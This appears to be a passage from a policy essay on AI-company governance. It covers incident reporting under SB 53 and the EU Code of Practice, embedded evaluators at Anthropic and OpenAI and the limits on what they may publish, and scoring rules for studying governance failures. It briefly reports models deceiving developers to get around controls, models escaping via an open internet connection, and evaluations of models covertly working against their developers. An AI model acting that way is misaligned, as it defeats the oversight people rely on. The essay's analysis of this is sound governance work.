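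Most of the law's categories of critical incident require that someone was hurt or that a catastrophic risk materialized. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception. The break-ins of summer 2026 injured nobody, and Anthropic's models had only used an open internet connection, so the company could reasonably have decided that its incidents did not qualify.

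The 15-day reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its fourth incident, and if the law had covered it, a report two weeks after the discovery would still have been on time. A study of governance would need the date each incident began as well as the date the company found it.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish annual figures that are anonymized and combined across companies. The law exempts the underlying reports from public records requests. The state's attorney general will publish similar figures on whistleblower reports. Officials will be able to compare companies that report under the same definitions, but outsiders will see only how the totals change from year to year.

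The EU's Code of Practice should produce more useful reports. Companies that signed it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the European AI Office and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must later explain the root cause and the chain of events, which could reveal whether staff raised a warning and how managers responded. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, but Meta has not and must show in other ways that it complies with EU law. The AI Office must keep the reports confidential, so again only officials can compare companies.

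Either regulator could make a proper study possible by releasing each company's results under a code name after a delay. In the meantime, SB 53 improves the evidence available for forecasts. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a court may sometimes rule on whether it kept a commitment. The fines also give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

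### What embedded evaluators can publish

Evaluators embedded in a company can see information that no regulator receives. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment.

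Evaluators have had different access at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and calls the evaluators' access "not comparable" to an employee's. The table also draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and on the terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

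| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic has no veto, but can redact within set categories and decides what falls into them |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable; Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
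| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire mainly informs OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

These terms are better than the earlier practice, which OpenAI described to the Future of Life Institute (2025) as reporting outside testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant." But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff the company has not approved in advance.

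Redactions can remove most of what a researcher would need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked about this, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report and accepted "that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Anthropic says the missing details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern, but a company that wanted to hide something could give the same reason.

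METR's work at Anthropic nevertheless provides a promising substitute outcome, which is whether an expert who has seen a company's private evidence thinks it supports the company's safety claim. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a no. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk was low, but said Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Scoring the evidence separately from the conclusion is useful because a company can be right by luck. But it would be unfair to hold these criticisms against Anthropic until evaluators have examined its competitors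 as closely.

The closest thing so far to comparable data on how AI companies manage catastrophic risk is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and described how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated, so it could eventually show changes over time. However, METR could disclose private information only with the companies' approval.

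Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments that test developers' specific safety claims. If every company had to make the same claims, such as "our monitors covered every training run last quarter," evaluators could score all the companies the same way.

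None of these assessments covers how test results reach the directors, which is central to the conduct claim. Transluce's agreement offers a way to study this, because OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted findings. Someone could compare those findings with what managers tell the committee about the same tests. If managers repeatedly left out the most serious results, that would be very strong evidence for the warning-sign argument, and complete briefings would be evidence against it. Outsiders would learn the result of the comparison only if the committee published it.

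### Results that should change minds

Both sides should agree on the scoring rules before anyone collects data, or each will find a reason to dismiss results it dislikes. The table lists some possible results and what they would mean. "Failures" here are slow detection of incidents, broken commitments, and safety claims that the evidence does not support.

| Result | Counts for | Counts against |
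|---|---|---|
| Disputes over safety information or decisions predict later failures, but ordinary disputes do not | The conduct claim | The character claim |
| Ordinary disputes predict failures just as well | The character claim | The view that fights over control reveal little |
| A committee's powers and access to information predict fewer failures, whoever leads the company | The structure claim | The view that formal arrangements make little difference |
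| Companies' failures rise and fall together, whatever their governance | The competition argument | All three claims |
| Companies with more public disputes have fewer failures | The view that visible conflict reflects openness | The warning-sign argument |

They should also agree on how strong a link must be to count. A likelihood ratio of 2 would raise a one-in-three suspicion of a company to 50%, which seems enough to matter to a regulator or a prospective employee. If the plausible range for the ratio lay entirely above 2, skeptics should concede. If it lay entirely below 1.5, governance disputes would be too weak a sign to be of much use. Any other result would be inconclusive. For example, a correlation of zero in a single study of nine companies would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.66 to 0.66.

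OpenAI's critics could now make the riskier prediction that in 2027 and 2028 OpenAI will find a smaller share of its own incidents than Anthropic and Google DeepMind will of theirs, after adjusting for the number of tests each company runs. If OpenAI does as well as the others, its critics should become less confident that its past disputes were a warning. Skeptics who expect no difference should be equally ready to change their minds if OpenAI does clearly worse.

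Any such study should also include an outcome that governance would not be expected to affect, such as how well a company's models do at mathematics. If the governance scores predict mathematical performance as well as they predict safety failures, they are probably measuring money or reputation.
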